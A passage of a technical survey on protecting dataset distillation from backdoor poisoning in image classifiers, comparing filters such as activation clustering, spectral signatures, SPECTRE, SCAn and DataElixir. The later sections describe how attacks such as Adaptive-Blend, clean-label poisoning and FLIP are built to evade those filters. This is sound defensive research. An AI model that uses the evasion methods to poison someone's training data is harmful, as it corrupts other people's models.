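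Diffusion models might remove the backdoor or preserve it, depending on their training data. A model pretrained on clean pictures may have no tendency to draw the patch, while one fine-tuned on the poisoned data could learn to reproduce it. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and the experiments described above neither confirm nor contradict them.

### When dilution is enough

Dilution works best against a small fixed patch on about 1% of the data, when the data is distilled by gradient matching to ten images per class. Under these conditions, the ASR was about 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10. A distiller who faces a careless attacker, or a crude attack designed for ordinary training, may well get this protection without adding a defence.

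A distiller cannot rely on distillation to remove a backdoor, however, because the attacker controls most of the conditions that affect whether it survives. The attacker sets the size and opacity of the trigger and can test the attack on a similar dataset with public distillation code. The distiller controls the method and the number of synthetic images, but using fewer images to suppress a trigger lowers accuracy and may not work. With the original distillation method at one image per class on SVHN, NaiveAttack still had an ASR of 0.577 with AlexNet and 0.612 with the ConvNet. With gradient matching on CIFAR-10, going from ten images per class to one raised the ASR from 0.133 to 0.214 with AlexNet and from 0.113 to 0.222 with the ConvNet, although the models trained on one image per class had a CTA of only 0.23.

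A distiller can measure dilution in their own pipeline by stamping a known test patch on a copy of the data, distilling it, training a model and computing the ASR. If the ASR is high, the pipeline preserves at least one simple trigger and the raw data need filtering. A low ASR applies only to the patch and rate tested, and a slightly different patch may still survive distillation. On Fashion-MNIST, making the patch one pixel wider and taller raised the ASR from 0.103 to 0.729.

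## How can poisoned examples be filtered out or repaired before distillation?

An honest distiller has every raw image and can try to remove the poisoned ones before distillation. The filters come from research on ordinary training, where the defender discards suspect images and trains a classifier on the rest. A distiller would apply the same filters, then distil the remaining images.

Most filters look for poisoned images in a trained network's internal features rather than in the pixels, because photographs in one class already differ so much that a small patch is hard to detect. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workflow. The defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data and lets the attack succeed. The network has then learned the trigger, so its internal features for an image containing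 the trigger should differ from those for a clean image. The defender uses the features to score each image and discards the images beyond a set cut-off. This workflow assumes latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples are separate in the model's internal features.

Two rates describe how well a filter works. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

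### Activation clustering

In the CIFAR-10 example from earlier, the airplane class contains real airplanes together with stamped trucks, cats and so on. A backdoored network puts all of them in the airplane class, but it responds to wings and sky in one case and to a white square in the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer:

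1. Train a network on all the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class, then compress each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
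5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step, deciding whether a cluster is poisoned, is difficult because k-means produces two clusters whether or not a class contains poison. Chen and colleagues recommend retraining the network without the suspect cluster and using the new network to classify the images in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of images that it assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poison if $l/p$ falls below a threshold, which is one by default. In their trials, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The most common other class also shows which class the poisoned images came from.

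Two tests take less computation because they avoid retraining. The first compares the sizes of the clusters, because a clean class tends to split fairly evenly and a poisoned one splits into a large clean part and a small poisoned part. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, one clean class split 70 to 30 and a class with about 30% poison split 71 to 29, so size alone could not distinguish them. The second test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the ranges overlap slightly, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and two poisoned classes scoring 0.10 and 0.09.

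The method needs no clean data, although some would help set the silhouette threshold. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. The method was also perfect on a set of traffic signs and a set of movie reviews. It worked almost as well when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, which made that class much more varied.

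Those are fairly easy datasets, and at least 10% of each target class was poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that feature clustering separates poisoned images from clean ones poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering did much worse in a later test in *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023). Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it flagged an average of 48.5% of the poisoned images and 48.7% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

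That test was unusual, though. The attackers poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, or 5,000 images, and gave them all one label, so about half of the target class was poison. A rule that treats the smaller cluster as suspect cannot reliably identify the poison when the poisoned and clean groups are about the same size. Zhou and colleagues were also introducing a competing defence.

### Spectral signatures

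Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a continuous score instead of splitting the class in two. For each class, the defender subtracts the average feature vector $\hat R$ from every image's feature vector $R(x_i)$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. This direction is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred features. The score is the squared distance from the average along it:

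$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The idea is that the trigger displaces all stamped images in the same direction, which stretches the class in that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images. The method requires no clean data, but it does require that assumed number.

Tran and colleagues prove when this must work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is poison, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average features of clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top direction separates the two groups almost completely if

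$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about $7.7\sigma$ apart for the guarantee to hold. At 1%, they must be about $24.5\sigma$ apart, which is why rare poison is harder to find. The filter may still work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, with a pixel or a small shape as the trigger, to a class of 5,000. The filter left between 0 and 57 of the poisoned images in the training set of a ResNet. Even in the worst case, with 57 of 250 left, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the trigger. The filter also worked on a class that mixed cats and dogs. It failed on raw pixels, so it depends on learned features.

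Not every backdoor leaves such a signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter found none of the poisoned examples in most of the class pairs tested. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code.

### What a 95% detection rate leaves behind

The number of poisoned images left after filtering matters more to a distiller than the filter's true positive rate. In a hypothetical class of 5,000 images, 500 are poisoned. The defender guesses that number correctly and removes one and a half times as many images, the 750 with the highest scores. If the filter catches 95% of the poisoned images, 25 remain.

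| | Before filtering | Removed | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Clean images | 4,500 | 275 | 4,225 |
| Total | 5,000 | 750 | 4,250 |
| Share of the class that is poison | 10% | | 0.6% |

The class loses 6% of its clean images, which is tolerable. But the defender doesn't know which class is the target. If the dataset has ten such classes and the filter removes 750 images from each, the other nine lose 6,750 clean images, bringing the total loss to 7,025, or 14% of the clean data. Underestimating the amount of poison leaves too much of it in the data. A defender who expects 200 poisoned images removes 300, so at least 200 of the 500 stay in the class however good the scores are.

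Whether 25 remaining images matter depends on the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 0.63 with 125 poisoned images and stopped working at around 64. With that trigger, 25 leftover images would probably be harmless. A stronger attack in the same paper reached an ASR of 0.856 with only 62 images.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a high detection rate did not stop the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, spectral signatures caught 94.5% of the images stamped with a simple patch and flagged almost no clean ones, yet the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 99.5%. The attackers had poisoned a tenth of the 100,000 training images, so the filter missed about 550, more than the 500 clean images each class starts with.

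### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures use only the direction in which a class varies most, but clean images often vary more in a direction unrelated to the trigger. For example, airplanes might differ mainly in whether they appear against the sky or on a runway, and the filter would then discard unusual airplanes and keep the trucks stamped with the trigger. Hayase and colleagues address this by rescaling the features so that clean images vary equally in all directions. If the images still vary unusually in some direction, the poison is probably the cause.

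To rescale correctly, the defender needs the mean and covariance of the clean images without knowing which images are clean. (The covariance records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.) Robust estimators exist for this problem. They come close to the right answer even when an attacker has chosen a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, provided that the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution and there are enough of them. SPECTRE uses one as follows:

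1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features of each class.
2. Project the features onto their $k$ leading directions.
3. Estimate the clean mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with the robust estimator.
4. Whiten the data, which means replacing each projected feature vector $h_i$ with $\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$.
5. Compute a quantum entropy (QUE) score for each image, and remove the highest-scoring ones, again up to 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.

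The QUE score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q_\alpha\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)},\qquad Q_\alpha=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened images, poisoned ones included. For clean data alone it would be roughly the identity matrix $I$, so $\tilde\Sigma-I$ measures the excess variation in each direction. The exponential gives more weight to directions with more excess. With $\alpha=0$, every direction counts equally and the score is just the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha=4$ throughout, which weights the top direction about 55 times as heavily as one with no excess. In one test, this setting left 30 poisoned images behind, compared with 69 for $\alpha=0$ and 97 for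 the top direction alone.

The projection in step 2 is necessary because the number of samples the estimator needs grows with the square of the dimension. The network produced 4,096 features per image, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. No fixed $k$ suits every attack. With $k=20$, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values. For each, they run the filter, whiten the data again using only the images the filter kept, and compute the average QUE score. Choosing the $k$ with the highest average raised the mean removal rate to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

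The same procedure also identifies the target class as the one with the highest average score. This was correct for every attack with an ASR above 0.33. It reduces the drawback shown in the worked example, because the defender can filter one class instead of all ten.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of retrained CIFAR-10 models in some of Hayase and colleagues' tests, where the attacker added a trigger to images of trucks and labelled them as deer. In the split trigger, each poisoned image carries one of three pixels, and the attacker shows all three together at test time. The periodic trigger is a faint striped pattern across the image. Hayase and colleagues used a simplified form of clustering that removes images at random from one cluster.

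| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 0.942 | 0.820 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| One pixel | 250 | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.880 | 0.001 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0.627 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.000 |
| Three pixels, split | 250 | 0.908 | 0.914 | 0.367 | 0.000 |
| Periodic | 500 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.004 |
| Periodic | 125 | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.916 | 0.000 |

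SPECTRE removed the backdoor in every case. In the third row, with 125 poisoned images, both older filters raised the ASR above its undefended level because they discarded clean images of deer and so increased the poisoned share of that class.

The second row is hard to reconcile with the original results for spectral signatures. Tran and colleagues failed to remove at most 57 of 250 poisoned images, while Hayase and colleagues found that the same method had almost no effect against 250. The two groups used different pixels and mostly different pairs of classes, which may fully explain the difference. If so, the filter's performance depends on details of the attack that a defender cannot know beforehand.

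SPECTRE also worked against label-consistent attacks. In these attacks, the attacker alters images from the target class, so that their labels look right to a human inspector, and adds a small patch to the corners. In the version with 62 poisoned images and an attack success rate of 0.856, SPECTRE removed all 62, while spectral signatures removed none.

Much of these results comes from the robust covariance estimate. In the one-pixel attack, the filter caught 124 of the 125 poisoned images when Hayase and colleagues whitened the data with the robust covariance, but only 51 when they used the ordinary covariance, which the poison distorts.

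### SCAn

The filters so far examine each class separately. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, use the other classes as a reference for what a normal class looks like. Their statistical contamination analyser (SCAn) treats the feature vector $r$ of an image as the sum of two parts:

$$r=\mu_t+e$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for all images of class $t$. The variation $e$ covers everything else, such as lighting or camera angle, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. On that assumption, a clean class forms a single cloud of points around its identity. A poisoned target class contains two overlapping clouds of the same shape with different centres, one for the real members and one for the stamped images. SCAn looks for the second cloud:

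1. Compute the network's features for the suspect data and for a small clean set.
2. From the clean set, estimate how identities vary between classes and how images vary within a class. The within-class covariance, $S_e$, describes the shape of a cloud.
3. Fit each suspect class as one group.
4. Fit the same class as two groups. Start from a random split, estimate the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, compute the separating direction $v=S_e^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, divide the images at the midpoint along it, and repeat until the split stops changing.
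5. Compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much more probable the observed features are under two groups than under one. If the test rejects the single group, report the class as contaminated.

The score therefore applies to the whole class, and the cut-off is the score at which the test rejects the hypothesis that the class forms a single group. The defender can then use the split from step 4 to identify which images to consider removing.

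Knowing the shape of a normal cloud makes the method more sensitive than clustering. Clustering needs a visible gap between two groups, but a test that assumes the right shape can detect that a class is too wide or too lopsided to be one cloud even when the groups overlap. Tang and colleagues designed the method for attacks that deliberately blur the gap. According to Qi and colleagues, SCAn and SPECTRE both reported nearly perfect results against various standard attacks.

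Unlike the other three filters, SCAn needs clean images. Tang and colleagues varied the clean set from 10% to 1% of the training set's size, or from 5,000 to 500 images for CIFAR-10. SCAn also assumes that images vary in much the same way within every class, which is more plausible for some data than for others. Faces turn in similar ways whoever is pictured, and traffic signs fade in similar ways whatever the sign. Airplanes and cats probably have less variation in common, although Tang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for many classification tasks and include CIFAR-10 among their test sets.

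### Filters that change how the network trains

Qi and colleagues object to the workflow behind these four filters, in which the defender trains an ordinary network and hopes that the poisoned images will stand out. Poisoned images separate only weakly from clean ones when there are few of them, and an attacker who knows about the filter can suppress the separation. But the defender controls the training and can use it to force the two kinds of image apart.

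Their method, confusion training, does this by attacking the dataset a second time. The defender takes a small set of trusted clean images and gives them random labels. The network trains on these and on the suspect data together, and the randomly labelled images carry much more weight:

$$\min_\theta\; w_c\,\ell(\text{trusted images, random labels};\theta)+w_r\,\ell(\text{suspect data};\theta),\qquad w_c\gg w_r$$

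The network learns from the random labels that a truck's appearance doesn't predict its class, so it can no longer fit an ordinary truck image to the label "truck". But it keeps the rule that a white square means "airplane", because the trusted images contain no white squares to contradict it. The defender then checks which suspect images the network still assigns to their given labels, and treats those as poison.

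For CIFAR-10, a trusted set of just 250 to 2,000 images can be enough. Defenders could take and label the photographs themselves or collect them from a reliable source. The set must be clean, because stamped images with random labels would weaken the rule the method depends on. Qi and colleagues report that confusion training did better than 14 other defences in tests on four datasets with 14 types of attack, though this result calls for some caution because they invented the method.

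A defender without trusted images might extract some from the poisoned data. Meta-Sift, a method by Zeng and colleagues that Qi and colleagues cite, selects a small clean subset from a contaminated dataset. This is easier than finding every poisoned image, since the defender can reject thousands of doubtful images and keep only a few hundred.

Other methods work during training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates suspect images by their loss in the early stages, then trains the network to break the link between those images and the target class. Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) first learns features without labels, so the network cannot connect the trigger with a class while it does so. Both methods aim to produce a clean model, but a distiller needs a clean dataset, so only the part of each method that picks out suspect images would carry over.

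### Repairing images instead of deleting them

The simplest repair is to correct the label. Once activation clustering has found a poisoned cluster and the class its images came from, the defender can relabel a truck image stamped with the trigger square from "airplane" to "truck". The square remains, but it no longer predicts the airplane class. Chen and colleagues repaired an existing model this way with 14 rounds of further training on the relabelled images, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. A distiller could also relabel the images and keep them in the data, but any that the filter missed would stay mislabelled, as they would with deletion.

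Zhou and colleagues repair the picture as well. Their method, DataElixir, uses a diffusion model to add noise to each image and then remove it. The noise destroys the small square along with the fine detail. As the model removes the noise, it redraws the detail from what it has learned about ordinary pictures, in which trucks don't have white squares in the corner. The full procedure is as follows:

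1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor that is present.
2. Put each image through five rounds of adding and removing noise, with 150 denoising steps per round. Save the last ten images from each round, which gives 50 candidates.
3. Classify the candidates with the backdoored classifier, and count how often the second most common label occurs.
4. If that count is below five and the candidates agree with the original label, treat the image as clean. If it is below five and they agree on a different label, treat the image as poisoned. If it is five or more, treat the image as suspicious.
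5. Find the target class by comparing the poisoned and suspicious images across classes. The target class should have more of them, and their candidates should scatter over more labels, since stamped images come from many different classes.
6. Replace the poisoned and suspicious images in the target class with one of their candidates, and give them new labels. Leave all other images unchanged.

The score in step 3 works because a stamped truck is classified as "airplane" until the trigger is removed and as "truck" afterwards, while a real airplane should remain an airplane. Zhou and colleagues choose a replacement fairly far from the original to avoid candidates that still contain part of the trigger. Poisoned images take the label that their candidates agree on. For suspicious images, a second classifier, trained on the data repaired so far, helps decide the label.

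The table below shows their comparison on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight attacks with 10% of the whole dataset poisoned. The last two columns are for the final classifiers.

| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean test accuracy (CTA) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 48.5% | 48.7% | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 60.9% | 7.0% | 90.5% | 78.8% |
| ABL | 59.5% | 3.4% | 86.7% | 12.2% |
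| DBD | 41.2% | 5.4% | 76.1% | 16.8% |
| DataElixir | 97.9% | 1.3% | 93.4% | 1.5% |

DataElixir did about as well on Tiny-ImageNet, with a true positive rate of 97.7% and an ASR of 0.8%. Against a simple patch on CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed below 1% when Zhou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. About 98% of the labels in the repaired CIFAR-10 dataset were correct. The comparison leaves out SPECTRE, SCAn and confusion training, so it doesn't show whether repair beats the stronger filters.

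The repeated rounds are necessary. When Zhou and colleagues passed each image through the diffusion model only once, the method detected 40.5% of the poisoned images and the attack success rate was 98.4%. Running an off-the-shelf denoiser over the data once before distillation is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

DataElixir does not need clean images from the dataset being repaired, but it does need a diffusion model trained on suitable images. A model trained on ImageNet repaired CIFAR-10 almost as well as one trained on CIFAR-10. Even a model trained on celebrity faces kept the ASR at or below 1.4%, though accuracy fell to around 90%. Repair can fail if the diffusion model has itself learned the trigger. When Zhou and colleagues trained one on data containing the same stamped patch, it reproduced the patch and the ASR was 99.8%, although it still repaired images with other triggers.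 A distiller should therefore not train the diffusion model on the data that needs repair.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Five rounds of 150 steps require 750 runs of the diffusion network per image, or 37.5 million for all of CIFAR-10. According to Zhou and colleagues, generating the candidates takes about 65% of the total running time. The work is easy to spread over many machines because each image is independent, and Zhou and colleagues plan to add existing faster samplers. A dataset the size of ImageNet-1K would still require a lot of computation.

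### What a filter adds to a distillation pipeline

| Method | What the defender must supply | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | A threshold for deciding which clusters are poison | One on the suspect data, and one more for each cluster that the defender checks by retraining |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the number of poisoned images | One on the suspect data |
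| SPECTRE | An estimate of the share of poison | One on the suspect data |
| SCAn | Clean images, between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set | One on the suspect data |
| Confusion training | A few hundred to 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 | One on the suspect data mixed with the randomly labelled images |
| DataElixir | A diffusion model trained on similar pictures | One on the suspect data and one on the repaired data, plus 750 denoising steps per image |

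For every method in the table, the main extra step is training a network on the full suspect dataset. A filter such as SPECTRE then passes over the images once to record their features and does some matrix calculations for each class. The original methods end by retraining a classifier on the filtered data, whereas a distiller distils that data instead.

How much computation filtering adds depends on the distillation method. SRe2L and related methods already train a network on the full real dataset, and trajectory matching trains several, so extracting the features takes almost no extra computation. If the filter finds poison, though, those networks have a backdoor, and the distiller has to retrain them on the filtered data before using them. Otherwise, a backdoored network would generate the soft labels even though the stamped images had been removed.

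Performance matching and gradient matching don't normally train a network to completion on the real data, so the filter requires an extra training run. That run adds only modestly to the time these two slow methods take, but it is a larger addition for distribution matching, which needs less compute. The random networks used in distribution matching probably can't replace the trained one, because they haven't learned the trigger and so wouldn't be expected to make it stand out. These comparisons are inferred from how the methods work, as the papers on the filters give no running times alongside distillation.

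These studies also do not show how well a filter protects a distilled dataset. Tran, Chen, Hayase, Zhou and their colleagues all judged their methods by training or repairing an ordinary classifier, and did not distil the cleaned data. Liu and colleagues applied SPECTRE and SCAn to already distilled images, which is a different problem with far fewer images.

The filters might work, because a filter can only find a trigger that its network has learned, and the triggers designed to survive distillation are easy to learn. For example, when Chung and colleagues trained ordinary networks on undistilled data, the networks learned both the plain white overlay and relax-trigger. However, even when a network has learned a trigger, the features of poisoned and clean examples may not separate.

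Of the attacks Zhou and colleagues tested, the one most like those overlays blends a pattern into the whole image. Spectral signatures found 98% of its poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but about 100 remained, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 57%. Distillation might dilute or preserve the remaining images, depending on the trigger.

The effect of losing clean images is just as uncertain. Losing 6% at random would barely change the average features that distribution matching reproduces, but filters remove the images with the highest scores. Among clean images, these tend to be the unusual ones, so the synthetic images might represent a narrower range of airplanes. A distiller could check both effects by running the test-patch experiment from the previous section with and without the filter, and comparing the ASR and CTA.

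## When do these filters fail?

A filter fails when poisoned images don't differ from clean ones in the way it relies on, and an attacker who knows the filter can often arrange that. It can also fail against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it if the defender misjudges how much of the data is poisoned. The evidence again comes from ordinary training rather than distillation. The detection rates should carry over to an honest distiller, but the attack success rates may not, because distillation can weaken or preserve the effect of the poisoned images that a filter misses.

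### Hiding poison among clean features

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean samples are separable in the model's latent space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two attacks to break this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Earlier attackers removed the separation by controlling the victim's training, but in these attacks the attacker only supplies images and labels, as a contributor of raw data would.

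Qi and colleagues start from a likely cause of the separation. In an ordinary attack, the trigger alone decides the label, so the network learns a signal for it that outweighs the rest of the picture, and this signal pulls the stamped images away from the others. The remedy is to make the trigger a less reliable clue during training. The blended version, Adaptive-Blend, works as follows:

1. Cut a full-size trigger picture into 16 pieces.
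2. Blend a random half of the pieces into each chosen image at 15% opacity.
3. Give half of these images the target label, and leave the other half with their correct labels.
4. At test time, blend in the whole trigger at 20% opacity.

The correctly labelled images force the network to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, so the features of stamped images stay closer to those of ordinary ones. The random pieces stop the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster, and the stronger trigger at test time makes up for the weaker association. Adaptive-Patch applies the same idea to small patches. Each training image gets one of four faint patches, two-thirds of the images keep their correct labels, and the attacker adds two opaque patches at test time.

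The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 relabelled images, or 0.3% of the whole dataset. Each cell gives the share of those images that the filter removed, then the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

| Filter | Ordinary blend | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patch | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 89.0% | –, 76.5% | –, 99.9% | –, 97.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 76.0% | 100%, 1.1% | 0%, 97.5% |
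| Spectral signatures | 53.8%, 58.6% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
| SCAn | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 78.2% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4%, 5.7% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 100%, 0.8% | 0%, 94.8% |

All four filters caught the ordinary patch and missed the adaptive one. The blended columns show a smaller difference because activation clustering and SCAn had already missed the ordinary blend completely. Only SPECTRE went from nearly full protection against the ordinary blend to almost none against the adaptive one.

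Hiding the poison from filters weakens the attack. With no correctly labelled images added, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison. With 200 added, it removed none, but the ASR without any defence fell from 89.0% to 74.1%. With 450, the ASR was 56.5%. The attacker must also limit the number of relabelled images, because both versions of the attack became much easier to detect as that number approached 1,000. When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best dividing line through the features, poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat. The features therefore retain some information about the poison that a better filter might be able to use.

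Distillation may also dilute adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade filters, more easily than the attacks that filters catch. Distribution matching reproduces the average features of a class, and a few images that barely shift those features have little effect on the average. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the full poisoned data. A trigger that is faint in a trained network's features could also be more prominent in those of the random networks that distribution matching uses.

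### Detectors that make other assumptions

Some defences don't look for clusters. Confusion training, described in the previous section, forces poisoned and clean images apart instead of relying on them to separate on their own. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL; Jin and colleagues) assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

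They define strength by the effect of one more example. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a network's average performance on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images contain that feature. The strength is then

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if adding one more training image that contains it makes the network much better at recognising it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, but grass is not. An effective trigger must be strong at some point as images containing it are added, because the network does not respond to it when no training image contains it, but does once enough do.

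To find the images that share the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how including each training image affected the prediction for every other image. They then searched for the group of images that most supported one another's predictions, and in most tests deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the data. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the retrained network still classified correctly, so higher is better. In a "dirty-label" attack, the usual kind, the attacker changes labels.

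| Attack and stated poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, second set-up, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

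Khaddaj and colleagues define the poisoning rate over the whole dataset. But on CIFAR-10, a 10% rate would then cover every image in the target class, so the clean-label rates may refer to that class alone.

Both newer detectors did well where the older filters failed, and the strongest-feature method stayed above 83% in all eight set-ups. However, its 100,000 training runs would take far more compute than most distillation, and it can also miss heavy poisoning. In a dirty-label attack on 5% of the dataset, there was so much poison that one more stamped image no longer changed anything, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has no obvious reason to make that change. The tests also left out the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether dropping the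 assumption of latent separability is enough to stop an attacker who plans for the new detector.

### Doctored images with correct labels

Clean-label attacks, such as the label-consistent ones that Hayase and colleagues tested, put the trigger only on images from the target class. A network can recognise those images without the trigger, so the attacker often distorts them slightly to make their normal content harder to learn, which leaves the trigger as the easiest clue.

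Correcting labels, the simplest repair, does not help here because no label is wrong. ISPL's assumption also holds less well, since a stamped airplane image still helps the network learn to recognise airplanes. In the last row of the table above, ISPL recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Some filters can still detect clean-label poison. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE removed all 150 clean-label images, and the ASR fell from 93.6% to 1.6%. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the images on average, leaving an ASR of 62.2%, and SCAn removed 66.7%, leaving an ASR of 32.9%. These figures are averages of three runs. The last two results closely match what would happen if activation clustering caught every poisoned image in one run and SCAn did so in two, with neither catching any in the remaining runs. If so, a defender who applies one of these two filters once gets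 either full protection or none.

### Changed labels on untouched images

FLIP, an attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh published in 2023, leaves every image exactly as it was and changes only labels. Crowd workers or an outside labelling service would have enough access to carry it out. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, describe the procedure, which borrows trajectory matching from dataset distillation:

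1. Train networks on an ordinary backdoored copy of the data and save their parameters throughout training.
2. Take the clean images and optimise soft labels for them, until a network trained on these images and labels follows the saved trajectory.
3. Rank the images by how strongly their soft labels favour a wrong class over the right one, and give the top-ranked images that wrong class as an ordinary label.

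A network trained with 1,500 changed labels, 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, classified 99.7% of trucks with a faint striped overlay as deer. No training image contained the overlay. Clean test accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Dey and Islam used this attack to find out whether filters perform poorly because of the test they apply or because of the features they apply it to. One simple test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). For a dog-to-cat attack, the AUROC was 0.546 on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, but 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. It was 0.995 on features from a control network of the same type as the first, trained on correct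 labels. Fitting false labels therefore changes a network's features so that those labels look plausible, which undermines any filter that relies on the features.

Their best-performing filter compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class, and flags images that are closer to another class's average than to their own. The table compares this filter with SPECTRE after retraining.

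| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | CTA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the easier attack but had to delete a fifth of the data. On the harder attack, neither method brought the success rate down to 6.1%, the rate at which a network trained on correct labels confuses dogs with cats.

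Using the public network is also faster, since one pass over the data took about 8% of the time of a training run, whereas SPECTRE needs a full run on the suspect data before it can score anything. That would suit distribution matching, which has no trained network for the filter to use. But DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy from nearest neighbours alone, so its features already separate this kind of image well. It might help much less on medical scans or satellite images, and Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, with one working trigger.

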